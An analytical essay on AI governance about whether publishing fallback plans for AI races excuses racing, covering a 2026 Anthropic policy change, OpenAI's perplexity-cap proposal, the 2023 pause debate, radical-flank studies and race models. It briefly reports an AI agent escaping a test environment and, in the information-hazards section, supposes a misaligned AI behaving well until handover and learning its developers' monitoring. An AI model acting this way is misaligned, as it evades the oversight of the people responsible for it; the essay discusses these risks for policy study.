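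The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI takeover. Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, also signed. People with such different views can't all want Anthropic to slow down, so the statement is better evidence of distrust of the company than of agreement about racing.

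The Center for AI Safety timed its press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) for Anthropic's initial public offering, dating it 18 November, the day before the sale. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that the offering raised more than $81 billion, the most in history, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The criticism evidently did not deter investors. But this doesn't show that Anthropic's reputation for safety attracted them, since they may simply have expected large profits.

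At the end of the month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors then copy them. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he accepts that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

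He offers recruitment as an example. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few people do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a reputation for safety helps a company hire, as the excuse argument requires, but it also gives rivals a reason to improve. The net effect depends on whether the practices that rivals copy reduce risk by more than Anthropic's success increases it by speeding up development.

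Critics have made the same complaint about safety jobs at AI companies, saying that these jobs attract idealistic engineers and that the companies can use safety work to look responsible and avoid stricter rules. Defenders reply that safety staff can influence their colleagues and monitor the company, and that only insiders can blow the whistle. At least one insider has objected publicly. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon was resigning after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. Anthropic's published policies had not reassured him, though we can learn little from one resignation about the colleagues who stayed.

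Anthropic has also slowed down since it dropped its pledge. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones.

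These steps count against the idea that a company will do nothing once it has an excuse, but they are small and voluntary. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### Attempts at a better main plan

A fallback is a weaker excuse if a credible agreement to slow down is on offer. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman made a proposal that might lead to one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

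Altman and Brockman argue that careful companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. Constantin reports their claim that OpenAI lost ground to competitors in September, when it paused work on its strongest models after an agent escaped from a test environment. Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping its pledge, but Altman and Brockman use it to argue for a common limit.

The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested it a week earlier and published the company's own scores. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki accepts that this helps competitors but considers shared safety measures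 more urgent.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's equivalent figures and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan argued that perplexity would make a poor limit by itself because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code, solve scientific problems and act as assistants. A limit on perplexity would therefore miss much of what makes models capable and push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Companies could also game the limit easily.

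In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. He used models that anyone can download and a score that combines many tests of ability. Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose about 52% as fast as for the best models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A cap might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models, especially since a cap would give those companies a reason to focus on improvements it didn't limit.

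The exchange falls well short of an agreement. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. A company could even use the proposal as an excuse to keep building while it praises a future limit. But the exchange was more than an expression of goodwill, because both companies published figures they would normally keep secret.

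A real limit would also make Anthropic's promises easier to enforce. The company has promised to match its competitors' caution if it has strong evidence that they are all being careful, but it currently has no reliable way to get that evidence. If outsiders checked each company against a shared limit, Anthropic could no longer say it didn't know what the others were doing.

### Does safety research help the reckless?

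Some people take the excuse argument further and apply it to technical safety research. They argue that without regulation, new safety methods could put the most reckless developers in the lead. The argument has four premises:

- Companies with more capable AI improve it faster than companies with less capable AI.
- Companies that follow higher safety standards improve their AI more slowly.
- Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe than careful ones.
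- Without strong advocacy and regulation, careful companies will adopt more of the safety standards that researchers develop than reckless companies will.

Each new safety standard then slows only the careful companies. Suppose two companies are level, and new standards slow the careful one by 10%. After a year, it is about five weeks behind, which is more than the usable lead CA23 expects Anthropic to have. By the first premise, the gap keeps growing, because the leading company has better AI to help with research and can attract more investment. The recommended remedy is to spend more on lobbying and policy, without cutting research if possible.

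The second premise is probably the weakest. Safety tests take time and computing power, and a careful company may turn down profitable contracts. But research that makes AI more reliable also makes it more useful, so adopting that research may speed a company up. Investors haven't avoided companies with a reputation for caution, as Anthropic's share sale showed. The leading companies have also remained close in capability despite their differences over safety.

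Some evidence also counts against the fourth premise. Anthropic reports that after it developed filters to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, some other companies introduced similar ones. Cheap methods that protect a company from scandal may spread without regulation. The premise is more plausible for expensive measures, such as a pause of several months, because rivals have a strong reason not to copy them.

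Another problem with the argument is that, without the research, a careful company would still want to make its AI safe but would have to use worse methods. Withholding safety work would therefore hurt the companies most likely to use it, while a company that ignored safety would lose nothing. Anyone who rejects the research on these grounds has to believe that the time careful companies lose by using it does more harm than their improved safety does good.

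A related worry is that safety research removes a useful constraint on AI companies. AI that makes obvious mistakes is hard to sell and easy to campaign against. If researchers fix the mistakes, companies can race harder at the same level of risk, and the public may lose interest in a pause. People make the same complaint about research on containing models that may be misaligned, since a company could cite it to justify continuing to use them.

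Sceptics reply that companies race for money, for national advantage or because they are inclined to build things, and would do so whatever safety researchers published. Anthropic's reasons for its February change partly support this view. The company cited competitors, ambiguous tests and slow governments, and did not claim that a new alignment method had made it safe to continue. But these are only reasons why companies want to race. Safety research could still affect how much resistance they meet, which is what the excuse argument is about.

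### What would show that a fallback caused racing?

The best evidence would come from comparing how people act after learning about a fallback with how similar people act without learning about it. As in the experiments on geoengineering, researchers could describe the same AI company to several groups of engineers, investors or officials, and randomly vary whether the description included a plan for racing carefully. They could then ask engineers what salary they would need to work there, and officials whether they would support a law to slow the company down. Another group could read the plan together with a 10–20% estimate of takeover risk. If the plan alone reduced objections and the version with the estimate did not, authors would know that including the estimate makes publishing safer.

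Anthropic's policy change allows a rougher comparison. If the new policy worked as an excuse, researchers might find fewer resignations over safety at Anthropic than at its rivals after February 2026, or more if it mainly alarmed people. The comparison would be difficult because Anthropic was also in a public dispute with the Pentagon at about that time, and staff may have stayed at the company out of loyalty.

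Internal records would be most useful for studying decisions by company leaders. Suppose a board had agreed to a six-month delay, read a published fallback, and then cut the delay to one month because directors thought the plan made it safe. That would be strong evidence that publishing the fallback had encouraged racing, particularly if a similar company that had not considered the plan kept to its schedule.

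A public document that quotes a fallback as a reason to race would be much weaker evidence. Companies give the most respectable reasons they can find for decisions they may have made on other grounds. A company that had already decided to race for profit would quote a safety researcher if possible and otherwise someone else. The quotation would show that the plan was useful for publicity, but not that the company would have slowed down without the plan.

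The lack of such quotations does not show that a fallback is harmless either. If the excuse works, it mainly keeps people from objecting, and an engineer who decides not to resign rarely writes down why. Authors can make misuse easier to detect by stating what a company must do before it can claim to be following their plan. For example, they might require it to support an international slowdown publicly and to announce in advance what would make it pause. Journalists and staff could then check whether a company that cites the plan has met its conditions.

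## Should campaigners say what they would settle for?

A campaign that publishes a fallback shows governments and companies what it might accept instead of its main plan. Suppose a campaign wants a six-month delay before each new AI model and admits that it would accept two months. A government that would have agreed to four months then has no reason to offer more than two. But if the campaign insists on six months, the government may refuse any delay.

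### The price of naming a second choice

Suppose a campaign wants a global pause, which it values at 100, but would accept mandatory safety standards, which it values at 30. If it asks only for the pause, it has a 20% chance of getting it and otherwise gets nothing, for an average value of 0.2 × 100 = 20. If it says it would also accept the standards, the chance of a pause falls to 5%, but it has a 50% chance of getting the standards, for an average value of 0.05 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 20.

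The campaign should therefore name the standards if it values them at more than 30, or if naming them would leave the pause with more than a 5% chance. The table shows the break-even point for other values if the chance of getting the standards is still 50%.

| Value of the standards | Naming them pays if the chance of a pause stays above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 30 | 5% |
| 50 | No minimum, since naming them pays even if a pause becomes impossible |

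Naming the standards also reduces the chance of getting nothing from 80% to 45%, and a cautious campaign might name them for that reason alone. But if the values measure how much each policy reduces the chance of a catastrophe, the averages already include the benefit of that lower chance.

Campaigners also have less leverage than most bargainers, because a government can pass a weak law without their consent. Holding out for a stronger one works only if they can withhold something the government wants, such as an endorsement or votes.

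In 2023, people who worried about AI risk argued over critics' accusation that some of them were promoting their second choice in public while hiding their first.

### The dispute of autumn 2023

The second choice was the responsible scaling policy, a kind of safety policy that includes a conditional promise to pause. Anthropic had adopted one in September 2023. In March of that year, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models.

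Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued in October that such policies were "pauses done right". He welcomed the public support that pause campaigners were building, but thought they had no coherent proposal. He reasoned that anyone who wanted a pause must have some idea of when it should end, so they should ask companies and governments to write that condition into a scaling policy. He had sympathy for people who wanted to stop AI altogether, but didn't think a stop was realistic yet. If one ever came, he expected it to be a scaling policy with conditions nobody could meet.

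He also had two tactical reasons. Companies give up possible future profits more readily than present ones, so they would agree more easily to rules for models they hadn't yet built. Early successes would also make later ones easier, just as US presidents gain influence with Congress by getting laws passed. In the example above, if winning the standards left a 20% chance of a pause later, they would be worth 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 44 instead of 30, and naming them would be worth 27 instead of 20.

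A defender of the open letter replied that outsiders should decide when a pause ends, because a company that pauses until it believes its AI is safe faces the same competitive pressure as before not to pause and to resume quickly. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge in 2026 supports this reply, although Hubinger had wanted governments to turn the voluntary policies into law.

Two posts published on 24 October took opposite sides. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop the idea of scaling policies, explained why he supported them. He wrote that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that also covered computer hardware would reduce risk more than they would. But he thought such a pause would be costly and politically difficult, and he did not want it to be "the only option on the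 table". He added that a pause in the West alone might backfire, because AI development could move to countries with looser rules and then catch up quickly on better hardware.

Christiano thought very good scaling policies could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He still called the remaining risk large, and thought people could fairly object to calling it "responsible" for private companies to impose a 1% risk of extinction. He also said voluntary policies could not replace regulation, and that he would have significant reservations about them if he expected them to make regulation harder.

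One commenter thought the tenfold figure was wildly optimistic and estimated that even a strong international treaty would only reduce the risk from about 60% to 50%. Christiano replied that his figure assumed international coordination and very good implementation. This disagreement affects what the campaign in the bargaining example should do. If scaling policies remove nine tenths of the risk that a perfect pause would remove, they are worth 90 on the campaign's scale, and the campaign should name them even if that ends all hope of a pause. But the policies may be worth almost nothing if companies adopt weak versions and then ignore them.

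The other post, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023), attacked people who kept quiet about wanting a pause. Leahy and Alfour, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, reported hearing many people in AI safety argue that stopping progress towards human-level AI would be great but isn't feasible, and that anyone who asks for it will lose influence over the policies that are. These people therefore avoided outright lies but chose their words tactically. Leahy and Alfour counted this as lying because it predictably led others to believe something false.

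They thought this silence had harmed their own campaign. Politicians and others told them that few experts wanted to stop, since the experts mostly praised scaling policies. They complained that Dario Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. Each person who kept quiet also made it harder for the next person to speak. They wanted research organisations to say publicly that progress should stop, followed by safety staff at AI companies and then any company leaders who agreed. They accepted that those who spoke out would lose influence at first.

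Commenters raised several objections:

- Staying silent about a preference may be misleading, but most people wouldn't call it a lie. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more achievable, as long as they don't hide that they would prefer $20.
- Some of the accused did not hold the belief that Leahy and Alfour attributed to them. Ryan Greenblatt, who later wrote the lettered list of plans, thought that well-implemented scaling policies required by a regulator could bring the risk below 5%.
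- An adviser who brings up extreme scenarios may lose the trust of officials, and an inexperienced campaigner can discredit a good policy for whoever proposes it next.

The minimum-wage example is a good answer to the charge of lying, but not to the complaint that silence can give the government a false picture of expert opinion even when nobody says anything untrue. If a hundred economists who want $20 all campaign for $15, a politician may reasonably conclude that economists think $15 is enough. The person who raised the concern about advisers shared this worry. Their conversations with people in AI policy had given them the impression that many were more worried about AI takeover but talked about AI-designed biological weapons because officials took those more seriously.

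Three days later, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, did much of what Leahy and Alfour had asked. He disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and that he had a financial interest in the company. In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if companies developed very advanced AI soon. He wrote, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now".

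He was much less sure that he should campaign for it, because he feared the result would be a partial pause. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. A temporary ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve their methods and stockpile hardware, so progress would be extremely fast once the ban ended. A badly enforced ban might stop only the developers who cared about risk. He thought a US moratorium would probably be good if it had broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first, but probably bad if it rested on executive orders that the next president would be likely to overturn.

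This adds an outcome that the bargaining example left out. If asking only for a pause also carries a 20% chance of a botched pause that leaves the world worse off by 20, its expected value falls from 20 to 16, and naming the standards becomes the better choice. But standards can be botched too. Karnofsky recognised that governments might treat scaling policies as sufficient and do nothing more. He proposed that supporters of these policies say openly that they also want stricter regulation, as he had just done.

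By the end of October, Christiano and Karnofsky had both said publicly that a good global pause would be safer than the policy they were promoting. Christiano denied ever having hidden this. In their case, the remaining disagreement was about which policy they should spend most of their time and influence on.

### Two camps or two plans?

The same argument returned in October 2025 with a new public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, used it to divide the AI safety community into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025). Camp A believes that superintelligence is inevitable and that its own company or country should therefore build it first, as safely as possible. Camp B believes that nobody should race to build it. Members of both camps, including the heads of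 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Tegmark offered the new statement to the chief executives of the leading US AI companies, but none signed.

Tegmark wanted politicians to notice this difference, since most of them thought people were simply for or against AI. But several readers objected that asking people which side they were on would harden the division. One complained that he had left out their position, which was to try for global coordination, invest in safety in case coordination failed, and not expect a fairly responsible company to stop by itself. Most people who write fallback plans hold this position, which fits neither camp.

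*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, divides the work on AI risk into two plans rather than dividing the people who do it. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go as well as possible if the race continues. The writer, who is pessimistic about alignment and was moving to work on Plan 1, sees no conflict between them, since someone can work on one plan and be glad that others are working on the other.

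The writer complains that Plan 2 seems to receive far more money than Plan 1, so even people with more hope in Plan 2 might do more good by funding Plan 1. Suppose safety research receives $100 million a year and work on coordination receives $5 million. Another $5 million would double the funding for coordination but increase the funding for research by only 5%. The money would be better spent on coordination unless doubling its funding did less good than the 5% increase for research. These figures are invented, and *Plan 1 and Plan 2* gives none. Someone who reposted Tegmark's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum had a similar impression that most of that movement's money and influence was in Camp A, but also gave no figures.

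Some commenters doubted that the plans were compatible. One pointed out that people who expect alignment to succeed have a reason to go faster, so confidence in Plan 2 can lead them to oppose Plan 1. Another thought that experts who work only on Plan 2 signal that the risk is manageable. A company that wants to race can ask why these experts aren't calling for a stop if the danger is so great.

Experts on Plan 2 can easily weaken that signal by supporting Plan 1 in public. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* asks them to do this by signing the superintelligence statement, and suggests that many hold back because their colleagues would disapprove. But a refusal can also reflect disagreement with the statement. One commenter who worked at OpenAI would not sign because the statement did not define superintelligence and because they expected a ban to drive development into secret projects.

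Fear of speaking first is easier to overcome than disagreement. Tegmark reports that someone at a leading company would have signed but was worried about their career. He invited people in this position to promise to sign if a certain number of their colleagues did. If ten employees will each sign only when the other nine do, none of them will sign first, but all ten can sign together once someone has collected their promises. Leahy and Alfour had hoped for a similar result in 2023, but their method relied on individuals being willing to take the risk of going first.

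The AI Futures Project's approach also depends on others joining in. It advocates a good plan rather than a lesser evil, and writes, "If enough people do likewise, it can happen." If everyone supports the best option that already looks achievable, nobody builds support for a better one. The project suggests that company leaders may be racing because they see themselves as the lesser evil and trust themselves with power more than they trust their rivals.

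This is a reason to recommend the main plan, and it doesn't require hiding the fallback. But the argument is weaker for someone who has to choose between policies next month, when the better option may not be available because too few people have joined.

### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

Some campaigners avoid calling for a pause because they fear it will discredit more modest proposals. Others hope it will make those proposals look reasonable. Sociologists study how the more radical part of a movement affects support for its moderates, which they call the radical flank effect.

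*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants first read about a group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied separately. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. It either marched peacefully or damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

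| Change in the other group | Support for the moderate animal rights group (out of 7) | Support for the moderate climate group (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| From peaceful to radical tactics | Rose from 5.01 to 5.25 | Rose from 69.3 to 73.2 |
| From moderate to radical aims | About 5.1 either way | About 71 either way |

Radical tactics made the moderate group look less extreme and raised support for it slightly, by about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderate group, but they made the group that held them much less popular. In the animal rights experiment, support for that group was 4.46 out of 7 when it wanted better conditions on farms and 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals for food.

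Other studies have had mixed results. *The Radical Flank* reports two experiments on protest movements with a violent wing. In one, the violent wing increased support for the moderates, and in the other it only reduced support for the radicals. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. More coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, was followed within a month by more favourable articles about the moderate group Fridays for Future. Comments also became more favourable on left-leaning news sites, but less favourable on right-leaning ones. Neither pattern lasted.

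In Britain, support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9% after a disruptive Just Stop Oil campaign. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) describes the evidence from real events as very slight. It also finds that Just Stop Oil had not turned the public against the UK's net zero policies, although the group's effect on support for climate activism was less clear.

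People who call for a pause in AI development mostly have radical aims and peaceful tactics. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues suggest that such people neither help nor harm groups that ask for less. But the radical and moderate demands in those experiments came from separate organisations, so an adviser who asks for a pause and then for safety tests might still lose credibility when asking for the tests. This favours having some organisations campaign for a pause and others for standards.

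Moderates may be tempted to attack the radicals. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained support by openly distancing themselves from radical ones. An organisation that wants safety standards might gain support in the same way by calling a pause extreme. Leahy and Alfour said supporters of scaling policies had treated them this way. If the organisation's members privately prefer a pause, they would be winning support for standards by damaging the policy they want more.

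*Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* describes how a new moderate position can make an existing one look radical. In its example, explorers in a collapsing cave are arguing over whether to go deeper or leave. A third group suggests going deeper with helmets on, which makes leaving look extreme. When a large rock falls, everyone might have turned back, but the moderates finally persuade the reckless explorers to wear helmets.

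The essay has no data, but the AI Policy Institute's poll fits its argument. In that poll, 63% of voters chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the only alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory standards. In the flank experiments, a radical demand hardly affected moderate groups. On this evidence, publishing a second choice is a bigger risk for campaigners who want a pause than calls for a pause are for campaigners who want standards.

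However, the poll made people choose between approaches. Bryson Gillette's survey let people support several, and many backed both a pause and regulated development. Naming the standards does less damage if voters and legislators see them as a step towards a pause rather than a replacement for one.

### Stating both

Campaigners can be honest without giving every policy equal time. They can state their preferred policy, then one they would accept, and say how much worse they think the second is. For example, a group could write that it wants a global pause, that it would also support mandatory testing, and that it thinks testing would leave most of the danger in place. It could then spend nearly all its effort on testing without misleading anyone who read the statement.

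Commenters on Christiano's post disagreed about whether this would work. One compared it to making climate scientists declare that ending capitalism would solve climate change, which might be true but would not help them. Another replied that saying a policy would solve the problem is different from endorsing it, and that one statement could easily make both points. A third doubted that the public would follow the distinction. The second commenter answered that campaigners needn't print the statement on bumper stickers but should include it in every detailed policy document, so that everyone with influence over policy knows what the experts would ideally want.

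A campaign can also support a policy without promising to stop there. A trade union that wins $15 an hour can go back the next year and ask for $20. This approach protects some of the campaign's bargaining position, because a government can't end the campaign by conceding the second choice. But a government may offer less to a group that will keep asking for more. If the standards are worth 44 because they may lead to a pause later, naming them is still better as long as the chance of getting them stays above about 34%.

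Campaigners should also say which versions of a policy they would oppose. Karnofsky's two examples of a US pause, one probably good and one probably bad, are more useful to a legislator than general support for a pause. Examples like these also make it harder for a government to pass an empty version of a campaign's second choice and claim that the campaign supports it.

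## What can rivals learn from a published fallback?

A campaign that names its second choice shows a government how little it needs to offer. A detailed fallback plan can reveal much more, including to unintended readers. In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of danger an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may do harm itself or help someone else do harm.

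Bostrom listed several forms of information hazard. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are a data hazard. A general idea can be an idea hazard if others can work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many known facts matters most. Fallback plans seldom contain weapon designs, so they are more likely to do harm by drawing attention to which facts matter. For example, a foreign government may already know where an AI company buys its chips, but not that the company's emergency plan would fail if one supplier stopped delivering.

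### Who could use what?

Readers can learn about the authors' intentions, their capabilities, the plan's weak points and the techniques it needs.

A published fallback can reveal intentions, such as when a company or government would pause, give way or give up. If a company announces that it will pause its most advanced work until a competitor is within a month of catching up, the competitor could hide its progress so that the company pauses for too long and falls behind. A foreign government that knew its rival would abandon treaty talks after a year could stall for a year. A misaligned AI system that knew when its developers planned to hand over control could behave well until then.

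Readers can easily infer a company's capabilities from its fallback plan, even if the plan gives no figures for them. If the plan needs a three-month lead, readers will guess that the company thinks its lead is about that long. Competitors and foreign governments can use this to decide whether cutting corners would let them catch up, and thieves can use it to decide whose models are worth stealing.

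A plan's weak points might be a supplier, a data centre, a law or a few staff. A hostile state could sabotage the data centre. A competitor could hire the staff or lobby against the law, and criminals could time an extortion attempt for the weeks when an interruption would harm the company most.

Authors often want rivals to have their techniques, because a competitor that copies a good alignment method becomes less dangerous. But methods that speed up safety research may speed up other AI research too. Criminals could also study a company's safeguards to find ways around them, and an AI system could learn how its developers monitor it.

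### When does knowing more make a race more dangerous?

Theorists have focused most on information about capabilities. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works is equal to the team's safety level. Otherwise, it causes a disaster.

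A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader needs only a large enough advantage to deter the team in second place. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster, and a leader that is ahead by 1 or more takes no risk. If each team knows only its own capability, a team cuts safety when it thinks it is weak. But the most capable team wins, so the winner takes large risks only if every team is weak.

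Applying their formulas to a race between two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Neither team knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams don't know even their own capabilities, but AI companies already know roughly what they can do. When one of them publishes its lead, the race moves from the fourth column towards the fifth. This raises the danger in the first three rows and lowers it in the last, where enmity is low and skill matters little.

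These are averages over all the leads a team might have. News of a large lead would make the race safer, but news of a near tie would make it more dangerous. The leading AI companies are close together, so an honest account of their positions would probably increase the danger.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one assumption and reached a more favourable view of openness. They let luck affect who wins. In the earlier model the highest score always wins, so a tiny advantage can be worth a large risk. In their model, a state that leads by *d*, after subtracting what it puts into safety, wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, it wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and over 99% if *m* is 10.

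States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are evenly matched cut safety drastically to get ahead. Unless the race is highly decisive, with luck playing little part in who wins, the first effect is larger and public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety improves a state's chances too little to justify much extra risk.

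The paper also describes how ignorance worsened the race to build an atomic bomb. The United States hurried partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. But a published German plan might not have reassured the Americans, because they might not have believed it.

### When does secrecy make restraint harder?

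In both of these models, each side chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead studied two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can develop AI. Whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

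The firms can avoid all risk by "pacing", Fudenberg and Koh's term for keeping level with safety research. Each is tempted to pull ahead because a lead is profitable. But if each can see what the other is doing, it can respond to a breach by racing, and the prospect of a permanent race can deter both from pulling ahead.

Secrecy weakens this restraint. Suppose firms can hide a new model for six months before releasing it, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. A firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't erase the first firm's lead.

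How much openness matters depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is low, the firms won't keep pacing however open they are. If it is high enough, pacing can last even when each firm learns of the other's progress after a long delay. At moderate risk, pacing lasts only if each learns of it quickly. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a benefit in letting outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, follow a company's unreleased work.

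However, faster information does not always help. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models why such firms might still race. In the model, a firm that stops can't restart, and it may suspect that its rival will never stop. If it would soon find out that its rival had stopped, it loses little by waiting for confirmation, so both firms may keep racing while each waits for the other to stop.

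In one of their examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational enough to stop. If we take the model's unit of time as a year, both firms might stop together when news of a stop takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive. At delays between about 7 and 28 months, they always race. Below about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival would soon find out and follow. A small improvement in transparency can therefore do harm by removing the chance that both firms stop together, even when a larger improvement would help.

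The models differ mainly in what a company can do with the information. In *Racing to the precipice*, a team uses it only to decide how much safety to give up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm uses it to check whether its rival is still showing restraint. A fallback plan that estimates a company's lead is more like the first case, since it describes the company's position on one day and nobody can verify it. Regular reports from an evaluator inside the company are more like the second. A company that wants rivals to slow down with it would therefore do better to admit an evaluator than to publish its lead.

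Companies could also share the research itself. In Gan's model, if every AI company published its capabilities findings immediately, each would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided jointly. None could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research added. Gan acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

A leader can also offer to share some discoveries in return for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical knowledge. A leader that had already published its whole fallback plan would have less to offer.

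### Threats and promises that rivals must know about

Some parts of a fallback work only if rivals have read them. Suppose a government could gain 10 by secretly breaking an AI treaty if nobody responded, but would lose 20 if the other side restricted its chip supply. It would expect to gain from breaking the treaty if it put the chance of a response below one third. If the other side has prepared the restrictions in secret, the government may put the chance at 20% and break the treaty. A credible public plan that raised its estimate to 50% would deter it.

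A company that would extend its pause if its competitors joined also gains nothing by keeping that promise secret. But rivals have to believe a promise or threat, so a published plan has to leave out information that would undermine it. For example, a government's threat to restrict chips won't deter rivals if its plan reveals that the restrictions would bankrupt its own suppliers.

Cryptographers have a more general argument for openness. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns the whole system, so long as the key stays secret. By this principle, a plan that fails once rivals know about it was already weak, because they may learn about it through spies or leaks while people still rely on it. In the earlier example of a secret plan that 20 people know about, the chance of a leak passes 50% within two years.

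Open designs also improve because people attack them. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a joint statement that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how the company's researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. Because HAWK's designers had published the method, others could find the fault before anyone depended on it. In a comment reposted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green hoped that such attacks would, at best, leave people with real confidence in the designs that survive.

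The principle applies less well to a plan that people can use only once. Cryptographers can attack a cipher thousands of times before anyone uses it, and users can change a stolen key in minutes. Nobody can rehearse an AI takeover in full, and a company whose only fallback turns out to depend on one data centre may need years to build a second one. During those years, everyone who read the plan would know what to attack. A fragile plan may also be the best one available, and then the company gains little from hearing that it is fragile.

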